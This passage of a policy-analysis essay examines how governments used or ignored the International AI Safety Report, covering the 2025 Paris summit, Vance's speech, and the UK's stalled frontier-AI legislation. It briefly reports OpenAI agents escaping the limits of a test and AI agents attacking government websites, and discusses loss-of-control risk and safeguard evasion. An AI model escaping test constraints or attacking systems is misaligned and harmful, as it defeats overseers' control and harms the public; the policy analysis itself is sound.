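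The 2026 edition also has a stronger disclaimer. The 2025 edition said only that it did not recommend specific policies. The new one adds that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach, and that the panel gave only technical feedback. This makes it harder to claim that thirty governments' nominees support a bill, though the sentence on evaluating open-weight models before release shows how hard it is to keep every "should" out of 200 pages. On balance, the changes probably help people who check quotations more than they restrain people who make them, because a journalist who looks for a missing caveat can now find it in minutes.

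## Paris, February 2025: a summit that set its own commissioned report aside

At the AI Action Summit in Paris, France and the United States made almost no use of the International AI Safety Report, whereas everyone described so far took at least half a sentence from the expert reports they cited. More than 30 governments, including France, China and the United States, had mandated the report, according to Greenberg in *First International AI Safety Report Published Ahead of Summit*. France left it out of the summit's declaration, and the American vice-president told the delegates that he had come to talk about something other than AI safety.

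### From commission to back room

Yoshua Bengio's team published the first full edition of the International Report on AI Safety on 29 January 2025. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) that the report would inform discussions at the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had listed the finished report and a foundation for AI tools in developing countries among the things to expect from the summit.

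The report came out twelve days before the summit, which gave officials time to read a summary and speakers time to quote it, but it was too late to shape the declaration. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, printed a draft dated 30 January, the day after the report came out, and the final text is almost word for word the same. Publishing just before a summit meets Carol Weiss's condition about timing only if officials are still considering the issue. French officials did, however, have earlier chances to use the findings, from the interim version and the draft sent to the advisory panel.

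Bengio presented the report on Thursday 6 February at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, as scientists opened the week of events around the summit. The Sun (Malaysia) reported that he called for heavier international regulation and said he was most scared by the possibility that humanity could disappear within ten years. These remarks went well beyond the report, which recommends no regulation and whose experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible. Bengio was entitled to his opinion, but his remarks gave some support to anyone who already saw the report as a campaign document.

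The report was on the fringe of the summit. On the second day, Microsoft and two French organisations held an invitation-only roundtable on what AI could learn from aviation, nuclear energy and other high-risk industries. Bengio was scheduled to present the report, which is nearly 300 pages long, in ten minutes from 5.45 pm, according to the programme in Renaissance Numérique's *AI Evaluation & Learning from High-Stakes Industries & Technologies* (2025). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended the summit, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room. Talks on security threats and on companies' safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city.

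Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, an overview for the Washington think tank CSIS, is less bleak. Caroli found Bengio "omnipresent" at the roughly one hundred side events, and thought that everyone outside industry seemed to be holding a separate and very lively summit. So plenty of specialists heard about the report, but the heads of government who could have acted on it were at the Grand Palais instead.

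### "Science, not science fiction"

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet reported in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, had used nearly the same words before the summit, according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on 'science'*. She asked policymakers to base policy on what AI can do now and put aside futuristic scenarios, "whether utopia or apocalypse".

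The organisers and speakers in Paris objected mostly to speculation about apocalypse and welcomed speculation about benefits. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the hall that the biggest risk could be missing out (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025).

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, put the organisers' view most plainly when she promised a shift "from science fiction to reality" in her introduction to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. Transformer reported that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Her remark about evidence was narrower. She said there was no evidence *today* of the risk of AI escaping human control.

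Read strictly, Bouverot's statement was close to the report's finding about existing systems. But the report's experts were divided about the next several years, the period a summit of governments would normally plan for, and she gave only the reassuring half of the finding. She didn't cite the report and may not have had it in mind.

"Science fiction" is also a poor label for a hypothetical risk. Engineers routinely assess reactor accidents that have never happened, and their work is scientific because of how they reason from what they know. Someone who read only the banner would conclude that scientists had settled the matter, but the governments' own panel had just reported that they had not.

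### What the declaration left out

The summit's declaration is titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists as signatories the European Union, the African Union Commission and 58 countries, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain found the text unclear on governance and weak on national security.

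The declarations from the two earlier summits had been more specific. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments including France declared that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse of AI or from problems controlling it. In Seoul in 2024, they agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier models, the most capable of their time, would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration does not mention thresholds.

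Negotiators also weakened the text they kept. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, a comment piece for the regulatory news service MLex, compares an early draft with the final text. In the early draft, governments committed to "a clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, but in the final version they only "note" those commitments. According to a commentary published by eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries, noting something in diplomatic language falls just short of ignoring it. The negotiators also dropped from the text the work of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

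The leaked draft shows that the weaker wording was in place by 30 January. A copy sent to European delegations a week later, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contains the same paragraph on safety and differs in substance only in a sentence about mapping AI governance. So what the Americans said in the hall cannot explain the change.

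American demands before the summit might partly explain why it set the report aside. In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had stipulated that the text should not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, lists the same three objections. The final text contains nothing on existential risk but plenty on sustainability and the UN, and the Americans did not sign. The organisers may have cut the language on safety to win an American signature, but it seems more likely that they wanted a different kind of summit, which they had been planning since early 2024.

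The declaration does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which had been published twelve days earlier. The word "risks" appears once, in a promise to keep addressing the effects of AI on "information integrity". The declaration is 799 words long, according to a column in the Deccan Herald, and it names UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the African Union's AI strategy, the G7's Hiroshima process and a forum in Thailand. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body that did not yet exist.

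There is a charitable explanation for this. About thirty countries backed Bengio's report, while every member state would have a stake in a UN panel, and the French wanted to include governments that the earlier summits had left out. Even so, the signatories could have mentioned both the report and the panel.

In the slides *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott, an academic from Victoria University of Wellington, called it a "big question" how the content of the side events could find its way into the agreement. In Paris that content could not have shaped the agreement, because the text was nearly final before most of the events took place.

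### Vance changes the subject

JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke for about fifteen minutes on the morning of 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said almost at once that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he called "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's gold standard and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries; excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off; AI had to stay free of ideological bias; and the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path". He criticised European rules on online content and data protection, and invited other countries to follow the American model. He also said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a line that headed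 The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

Vance did not mention the International AI Safety Report or dispute its findings. He didn't say that loss of control was impossible, or that AI models gave no help with biological weapons. He came closest to contradicting the report when he said that AI would never replace human beings, since the report includes job losses among its risks. But he was answering AI industry leaders rather than the panel, and he offered no evidence. In remarks prepared for the day before, Christy Hoffman, the general secretary of UNI Global Union, had warned that modest projections show AI displacing many millions of workers within five years.

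Vance did talk about some dangers, including the theft of American chips and AI technology and authoritarian governments' use of AI for censorship. He also warned that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom the regulation would benefit. That argument has some merit, given what compliance costs small companies. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI analyst and forecaster Peter Wildeford agreed with much of the rest of the speech but objected that the big technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. This dispute is about companies' motives and has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

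The report's findings could not refute Vance's speech, because he made almost no claims of the kind the report assesses. His choice of topics may have been unwise, but it was not a factual claim that experts could show to be false.

The inequality given earlier for the evidence dilemma helps to explain this. Rearranged, it says that a rule is worth adopting now if

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose the loss *L* is 100 and the rule has an even chance of working, so *e* is 0.5. If the rule's cost *C* is 5, then *p*, the chance that the harm comes before firm evidence, has to exceed 0.1, and a report that persuades an official to raise *p* from 0.05 to 0.2 will change the decision. If *C* is 60, *p* has to exceed 1.2, which is impossible for a probability, so nothing the experts discover about *p* will change the decision. Vance said that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing" one of the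 most promising technologies in generations. Someone who believes that is probably in or near the second position, and so has no need to dispute the report and little reason to read it.

Evidence of a much larger *L* could reopen the question, because it would bring the threshold back below 1. That may be partly why some safety advocates talk so much about extinction. A close study of *C* could also reopen it. Vance said that the United States would probably receive over half of the roughly $700 billion that the world was expected to spend on AI in 2028, and he credited its open regulatory environment for American companies' investment. But a forecast of investment doesn't show what a particular safety rule would cost. The International AI Safety Report didn't cover the subject Vance had chosen, because it leaves out the benefits of AI.

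Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, tried to join the two subjects together by saying that there could be no innovation without safety. The declaration contains a similar sentence, in which harnessing the benefits of AI "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". If that is true, evidence about risk is also evidence about opportunity, and Vance could not have set it aside so easily. But neither Russell's remark nor the declaration came with any support. The argument needs research on how accidents affect the adoption of a technology. (Nuclear power would be an obvious place to start.)

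The hosts had shifted the summit's focus from safety to investment before Vance, who got most of the attention, arrived. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI and to promote the country's nuclear electricity. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke after Vance, announcing a €200 billion plan and promising to cut red tape. Within hours, the Commission had dropped its proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios that the mood was very different from that of the earlier summits. OpenAI executives said that in private meetings government leaders were more interested in getting data centres built than in safety.

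### How the camps read the outcome

Most safety advocates were appalled. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process that began at Bletchley. The institute had urged countries not to sign. When the draft leaked, Russell called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Bengio wrote that science showed major risks on a time horizon that required world leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the opportunity to do so. His own report is more cautious. Its experts disagree about the time horizon, and it avoids policy judgements such as what the risks require of world leaders.

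Wildeford wrote the fullest defence of the report. He thought it was well done and that France was "dangerously wrong" to dismiss it, as the organisers had done by pushing it into one of many side events and then ignoring it. He fairly summarised its view that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. He was less careful when he listed AI permanently evading human control among the emerging risks for which there was scientific evidence, because the report had called that risk hypothetical. Encode, an advocacy group, made more modest use of the report. It cited the report strategically but accurately, using its late additions about new capabilities to argue that the summit's tone was out of touch with the speed of progress.

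*The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, by thezvi, collects reactions to the summit, including an analogy from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. He asked readers to imagine that the organisers of the 2015 Paris climate summit had renamed it the "Energy Action Summit", invited the fossil fuel industry, ignored the IPCC's reports and produced an agreement that did not mention climate change. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since the 2025 declaration does mention safety and commends the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on it. It also overlooks that governments approve the IPCC's summaries but had not approved Bengio's text.

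Business groups were pleased, mainly with Vance's speech. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precautionary regulation. At the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, however, called the summit a missed opportunity in a statement that also cited the report.

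Mark MacCarthy, a skeptic who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, saw the summit as a chance to marginalise "so-called existential risks" for good. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he was glad to see the term "AI safety" go. He argued that policymakers had adopted it because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them, and the term was elastic enough to cover real dangers while also satisfying the people he calls doomers.

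MacCarthy still wanted governments to keep the testing institutes, and he praised the British and American ones for their joint evaluations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He listed biological and chemical weapons made by non-experts, cyberattacks and disinformation as real and urgent risks, and he also wanted the institutes to examine bias. Bengio's panel covered all of these. MacCarthy and the panel differ over loss of control, which he considers a distraction and on which the panel recorded disagreement. But the panel also recorded substantial debate about biological weapons made by novices, so MacCarthy was making his own judgment when he classed them firmly as real rather than speculative.

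MacCarthy and Wildeford both read the declaration as a turn away from the risks of advanced AI. Wildeford was glad that the United States and Britain had refused to sign, because the text ignored those risks. MacCarthy called the refusal a missed opportunity, because signing could have cemented the end of the existential-risk agenda. The American government's reasons probably had little to do with either view. Caroli reports in the CSIS overview that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

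Fu Ying complained instead about the report's length. Fu, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs now at Tsinghua University in Beijing, shared a panel with Bengio at a Tony Blair Institute event just before the summit opened. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she thanked him for the "very, very long" document, said that the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages, and added that she hadn't finished it. Hersey reports that she had read the first hundred pages. An account of the summit in the library of AI for Good, a United Nations programme, sums up her verdict as "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read").

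Fu Ying said nothing against the findings, so her joke should not be taken as China rejecting the report. In Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), her university's own account, she called for work on AI safety to rise above geopolitical interference and said that China was willing to take part. Still, if an invited speaker at a session on the science of AI safety had read only a quarter of the text, few ministers are likely to have got beyond the executive summary.

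### The organisers' case

The French had a serious argument for widening the agenda. The Bletchley summit had been limited to about a hundred people from thirty countries, while Paris had more than a thousand from over a hundred countries. The French government pointed out that only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. For most of those 119, a shortage of computing power, data and trained people is a more pressing problem than the behaviour of a frontier model that someone else may build. The press kit also covers the concentration of AI in a few companies, AI's effects on work, and a forecast that the industry would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023.

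The summit launched a platform for public-interest AI, which Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called promising. Wildeford, despite his criticism, thought it clearly good that France was putting money into Current AI, a new foundation to help lower-income countries, with $400 million to start. The signatories also agreed to set up a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp concluded that the sustainability of AI had entered international politics and would remain there. The commentary from eTrade for all goes further and calls the summit a "triumph of clarity and purpose" because it turned from speculative long-term risks to jobs and the public good.

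The organisers still saw some value in the scientific work. Their press kit describes three public goods, science, solutions and standards, and credits Bletchley with starting the first, "a solid scientific consensus". In the organisers' view, it was now time for technical tools and common standards. The summit account in the AI for Good library examines Bengio's report in some detail but finds it "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". France had also set up a national institute for AI evaluation, and on the second day up to 300 AI developers and security experts rehearsed their response to cyber crises involving AI.

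This defence justifies a broader programme but not leaving out the report. The 2025 edition includes job losses and environmental damage among its thirteen risks, so the organisers could have quoted it in support of their own themes. The signatories recognised a need for more shared knowledge about AI and jobs, but didn't mention that a panel backed by many of their own governments had just summarised what was known. The report is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the science was finished and solutions came next. It found existing tests unreliable, and developers can't easily agree on standards for tests that don't yet work.

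The organisers also fell short of their own plan. The press kit promised a chance to take stock of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. In their RUSI commentary, Campos and Touzet report that the programme included no follow-up by the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Several, including Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, had published theirs. Mistral, the French company whose products the summit showcased, had made the same promise but had not published one.

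Some people who shared the organisers' priorities were also disappointed. Claire Fernandez, who runs the digital rights organisation EDRi, told Hersey that the summit had completely ignored the harms of AI to people and the environment. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, the think tank that co-hosted Bengio's ten minutes, told Euronews (2025) that words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing without a shared understanding of them.

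### Disputing, sidelining and silence

The three ways to discount an expert report are to dispute it, to give it a marginal place, and to not mention it. All three, or something close to them, happened in Paris. Each calls for a different response from anyone who thinks the report deserves better.

Disputing a report means saying that a finding is wrong or poorly supported. Ciarán Seoighe's note of dissent on the interim report came close to this, and Bouverot's "no evidence" claim was the nearest example in Paris. Disputing a report is demanding because the critic has to name a finding and may be mistaken. It is also useful because the authors can answer or revise the text. Bengio's team rewrote its findings on loss of control and marginal risk within a year, so an objection had a reasonable chance of changing the report.

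Summit organisers can give a report a marginal place without taking a position on its contents. With five themes and a hundred side events, they can say that the programme was full and point to the report's side event as proof that they listened. The best way to test that explanation is to see whether they used the report where it would have helped them. The French did not use it on jobs or on energy, so a crowded timetable is at most part of the explanation. Somebody would have had to argue for a main-stage slot for Bengio months earlier, while the organisers were still drawing up the programme, because better science would not have secured it.

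Silence about a report is the hardest response to answer, because there is no statement to check or correct. It can also be innocent, since most speeches and declarations leave out most reports. The declaration lists many international initiatives and a future scientific panel, so its silence about the existing one looks deliberate. Vance's silence is harder to interpret, because the documents he talked about were laws and an executive order rather than research. He may have decided to ignore the report, or nobody may have told him about it. The rules for the International AI Safety Report don't oblige any government to reply to its findings, so France and the United States faced few consequences for saying nothing.

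## Britain: the government that commissioned the report

Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration, but it could hardly disown the International AI Safety Report. It had commissioned the report, housed the secretariat and published the first full edition on its website. Three days after the refusal, a British minister quoted the report in Munich. The same government had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but in early December 2026 it still had no bill.

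### January 2025: evidence "to seize the opportunities"

The government presented the 2025 edition as a British achievement. In the press release of 29 January, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Britain was "at the forefront" of building a global consensus on responsible AI. He added that the report would give decision-makers the evidence they needed "to seize the opportunities of AI", an odd claim because the panel had left the benefits of AI outside its scope.

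Kyle sent the report to Parliament the same day. His covering letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, began with the growth blueprint that he and the prime minister had launched earlier that month, and mentioned the report in the second paragraph (Kyle, 2025). He passed on one finding, that people can enjoy AI's benefits safely only if the risks are managed. He also told her that the report recommended no policies and that Britain had commissioned it.

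This is close to Christina Boswell's legitimising function of knowledge, but it does not count as legitimating use, because Kyle did not offer the report as the reason for the blueprint or any other decision.

### A refusal that made no use of the report

Britain declined to sign the declaration in Paris on 11 February. Its official reason was that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". A Downing Street spokesman said "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*.

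Ministers repeated that sentence, with small changes, for months. Lord Vallance, the science minister, used it in a written answer to the Lords on 26 February (Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Feryal Clark, a junior minister, added on 7 March that Britain had worked hard on the text but could not agree to all of it (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). In April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted removed. Vallance offered to write to her with the precise details, according to the official record reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated the original sentence when she wrote to a different peer in July, and did not identify the words.

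The report would have strengthened Britain's case, since it covered the security risks that the declaration left out. Britain could have objected that the declaration ignored evidence both governments had asked for. But ministers did not cite the report as a reason for the refusal, so they did not use it to legitimate their decision. Perhaps officials did not want to embarrass the French any further. The public statements do not show whether the report influenced the refusal.

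Many commentators thought that Britain was lining up with Donald Trump's administration to avoid tariffs. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, an analysis from Queen Mary University of London, doubts this "undeniably convenient narrative" and looks for domestic causes, starting with the government's hopes that AI would drive growth. The timing fits, since the growth blueprint came out before Trump's second term had properly begun.

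### From safety to security

On 14 February Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, relies mainly on the institute's own research. He said that in 2024 models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and that every model the institute tested was vulnerable to attacks that evade the model's safeguards.

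He cited the International AI Safety Report only when he turned to the future. He said it "warns us" that once AI agents act without people directing them, "we must consider the possibility" of risks from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. He then added, without attributing the claim to the report, that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Ten days later he repeated the passage about the report almost word for word, in a letter to Onwurah (Kyle (2025)) and in a written statement to both Houses (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). The press release for the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, doesn't mention the report.

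The decision to focus on security came before the citation, if the people involved are right about their own history. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus had been on security "from the start", which means from late 2023, before even the interim report. Kyle told an interviewer, in a video report by Brooksl, that he had watched the institute work on chemical, biological and radiological risks for six or seven months and wanted to be honest with the public about it. His citing a January 2025 report in support of that focus was therefore a legitimating use, though a mild one.

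The record does not show when Kyle decided to rename the institute. He announced the new name sixteen days after the report came out. But the report's secretariat sat inside the institute, so British officials had known the drafts for months, and the report may have influenced his decision even though he seems to have made it before publication.

Kyle's wording was fairly careful, since "consider the possibility" is about as far as a divided panel would go. He left out the experts' agreement that existing systems could not escape control, but that matters little in a passage about the future. His treatment of bias is harder to defend. In the same speech he said that the institute's scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". The 2025 edition treats biased outputs as an established harm and loss of control as a hypothetical one, yet Kyle cited the panel on loss of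 control and put bias outside the institute's remit. He reasonably argued in his letter to Onwurah that other parts of his department deal with bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. But his Munich speech did not indicate that bias was on the panel's list. The mismatch disappeared when the 2026 edition dropped bias as well.

### The bill that kept receding

Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it took office in July 2024. The later wording is worth following in order:

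- 8 July 2025: the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to meet its manifesto commitment, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told an MP who had asked about mandatory testing before release.
- 24 July 2025: Twycross wrote that ministers were "clear in our ambition" to legislate, but that any law must fit a broader global approach and keep the burden on business low.
- 28 October 2025: Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI, answered another question about mandatory testing by pointing to the institute, which had tested over 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*).
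- 3 February 2026, the day the second edition came out: "We will legislate where necessary", the government told the Lords, and carefully, without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament (2026)).
- 28 April 2026: regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, wrote Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.
- 16 July 2026: in a Lords exchange on AI legislation, a minister offered a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the institute (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).
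- Mid-September 2026: a spokesperson conceded that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

A definite promise had become conditional within about seven months. Some complaints came from people worried about business. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer objected that companies had to prepare for rules that might be heavy-handed while the government left them "in a state of flux".

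By the autumn ministers were under much more pressure. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test, and the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Reports followed of AI agents attacking government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Narayan nevertheless told an audience at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model in the country. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this overstated English law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material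 risks a civil claim from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. The argument also doesn't cover models trained abroad and sold in Britain.

Ministers said they were waiting because of copyright, the cost to business, the need for a global approach and the case for regulating AI at the point of use. The panel's findings do not specifically support any of these reasons, and ministers did not claim that they did. The delay is therefore a poor example of legitimating use. An opponent of the bill could easily have quoted the warning about "ineffective or unnecessary" measures in the report's discussion of the evidence dilemma, but the government relied on other arguments in the answers above.

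### Quoting Bengio instead of his report

Members who wanted a law also often cited other sources instead of the report. On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a Commons debate on AI safety and called for an AI bill. He thanked PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, for helping him prepare. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), he quoted Bengio as saying that if we build AIs that are smarter than us and compete with us, "we're basically cooked". He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but did not cite the International AI Safety Report.

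Mohamed's choice is understandable, because Bengio's own opinion is far more quotable than his summary of a hundred people who disagree. But it weakened Mohamed's case, because a minister can dismiss one scientist's opinion more easily than the findings of a panel that Britain commissioned. Fifteen days earlier, Bengio's team had published the update with its figures on how often attackers still get past models' safeguards. Those figures are less dramatic than extinction, but much harder to dismiss in a debate about whether companies' own precautions are enough.

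Onwurah intervened with an argument that did not rely on a report. She had worked at the communications regulator Ofcom when Britain chose not to regulate the internet, in order to support innovation. She argued that the result was a market of a few large companies, without the diversity or safety people had hoped for. She also told the House that the technology secretary had assured her committee that the government would legislate wherever there was a need, but had not committed to an AI bill.

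Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked in the Lords on 29 January 2026 about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament (2026)). In June Baroness Alexander, also Labour, told the House that cross-sectoral regulation "will come" and that the only question was when (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked the same month whether Britain should champion binding international obligations in place of voluntary commitments that he thought had clearly failed (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

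Peers had an accurate account of the report in a House of Lords Library briefing. It gives the experts' agreement that current systems cannot undermine human control, and then the report's observation that some have begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the relevant capabilities. Kyle had mentioned neither point in Munich.

The plainest use of the report against the government came from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. In October 2025 he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He said that ministers had announced no plans to address the broad range of current risks set out in "their own International AI Safety Report". He expected the promised bill to cover only future models, and so to do nothing about systems like ChatGPT. This is strategic citation, though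 it represents the report's list of risks fairly. "Their own" overstates the government's role, since it commissioned the report but did not control its text. A list of risks also does not by itself show that Britain needs a new law for each of them. Birtwistle supported that judgement with other evidence, such as under-resourced regulators and the lack of any regulator for recruitment.

### The institute takes the report's place

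Official answers after February 2025 sometimes leave out the report where it would have been relevant. In July 2025 an MP asked what the government was doing to raise awareness of AI risks. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed the National Security Strategy, a government analysis of long-term risks, and the AI Security Institute. In March 2026, six weeks after the second edition, a peer asked about Britain's role in international AI safety governance. Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the institute's agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts and its work coordinating an international network of testing bodies. She didn't mention that Britain had started the best-known international assessment in the field.

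The prime minister's most urgent statement on the subject also did not mention the International AI Safety Report. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had taken office that year, warned that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a "dangerous tipping point". He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute and on conversations with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

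A sensible explanation for this is that the institute comes closer than the panel to meeting Carol Weiss's conditions for direct use. The institute can answer a minister's question in days, with access to unreleased models, while Bengio's panel produces a general survey about once a year. The government commissioned the panel and built the institute, and it seems to have preferred the faster source of advice. The drawback is that the institute, unlike the panel, works for ministers.

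### Evidence before legislation

Ministers defend all this by arguing that the state needs to understand AI before it can regulate it well. In a letter of February 2025, Kyle described the institute's task as building up "a scientific basis of evidence" for policymakers. Narayan (2026) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little because nobody could enforce them until 1833, when the state appointed its first four factory inspectors. He argued that protecting people from a new technology therefore takes expert institutions as well as statutes. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone.

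The history is a good argument against passing a law and doing nothing more. It gives less support for having an institute without a law, because the factory inspectors had rules to enforce and the AI Security Institute has none. Kyle had said in Munich that the institute's testing was neither a barrier to market access nor a "blocker to innovation".

On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the more damaging point in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised the institute but noted that the institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. That does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or that companies will disclose incidents, and it leaves open what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The first of the ten gaps the committee listed in Britain's arrangements was the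 lack of any definition of acceptable risk, and another was the lack of powers to halt deployment.

If evidence should come first, a government needs a way to get it from companies that would rather not provide it. The evidence-first argument counts only against laws that restrict models, and if anything it supports laws that compel access and incident reports. Ministers seem to have accepted part of this in practice. In mid-October they tabled a clause to a cyber security bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

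Burnham's plan was milder in tone. He proposed four international guardrails, including independent checks on developers, to be agreed as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and he asked, rather than required, companies to be transparent. Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, "Principles are not laws." On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the BBC a new reason for not legislating to slow frontier AI. He said a British law would be counterproductive if it led American developers to withhold their best models, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

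In the terms of the earlier inequality, Reynolds was claiming that the cost *C* is high and the chance *e* that the law works is low, so a grimmer edition of the report would do little more to counter his argument than it would to counter Vance's. Evidence of how companies behave when a large market regulates them would bear on his claim. Birtwistle had already pointed out to Parliament that the European Union has special rules for the most powerful models, and that almost all the major AI companies had signed up to them.

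## California, 2024 to 2025: a veto, an expert panel and a law

Britain commissioned an expert report and has yet to pass a law on frontier AI. California began with a bill on frontier models, which its legislature passed in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then asked a panel of academics for the kind of analysis he said it lacked. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower law, SB 53. The panel wrote its report for lawmakers, and the staff of an Assembly committee printed long extracts from the letters from both sides, so it is unusually easy to check who quoted what.

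### SB 1047 and the senators' roadmap

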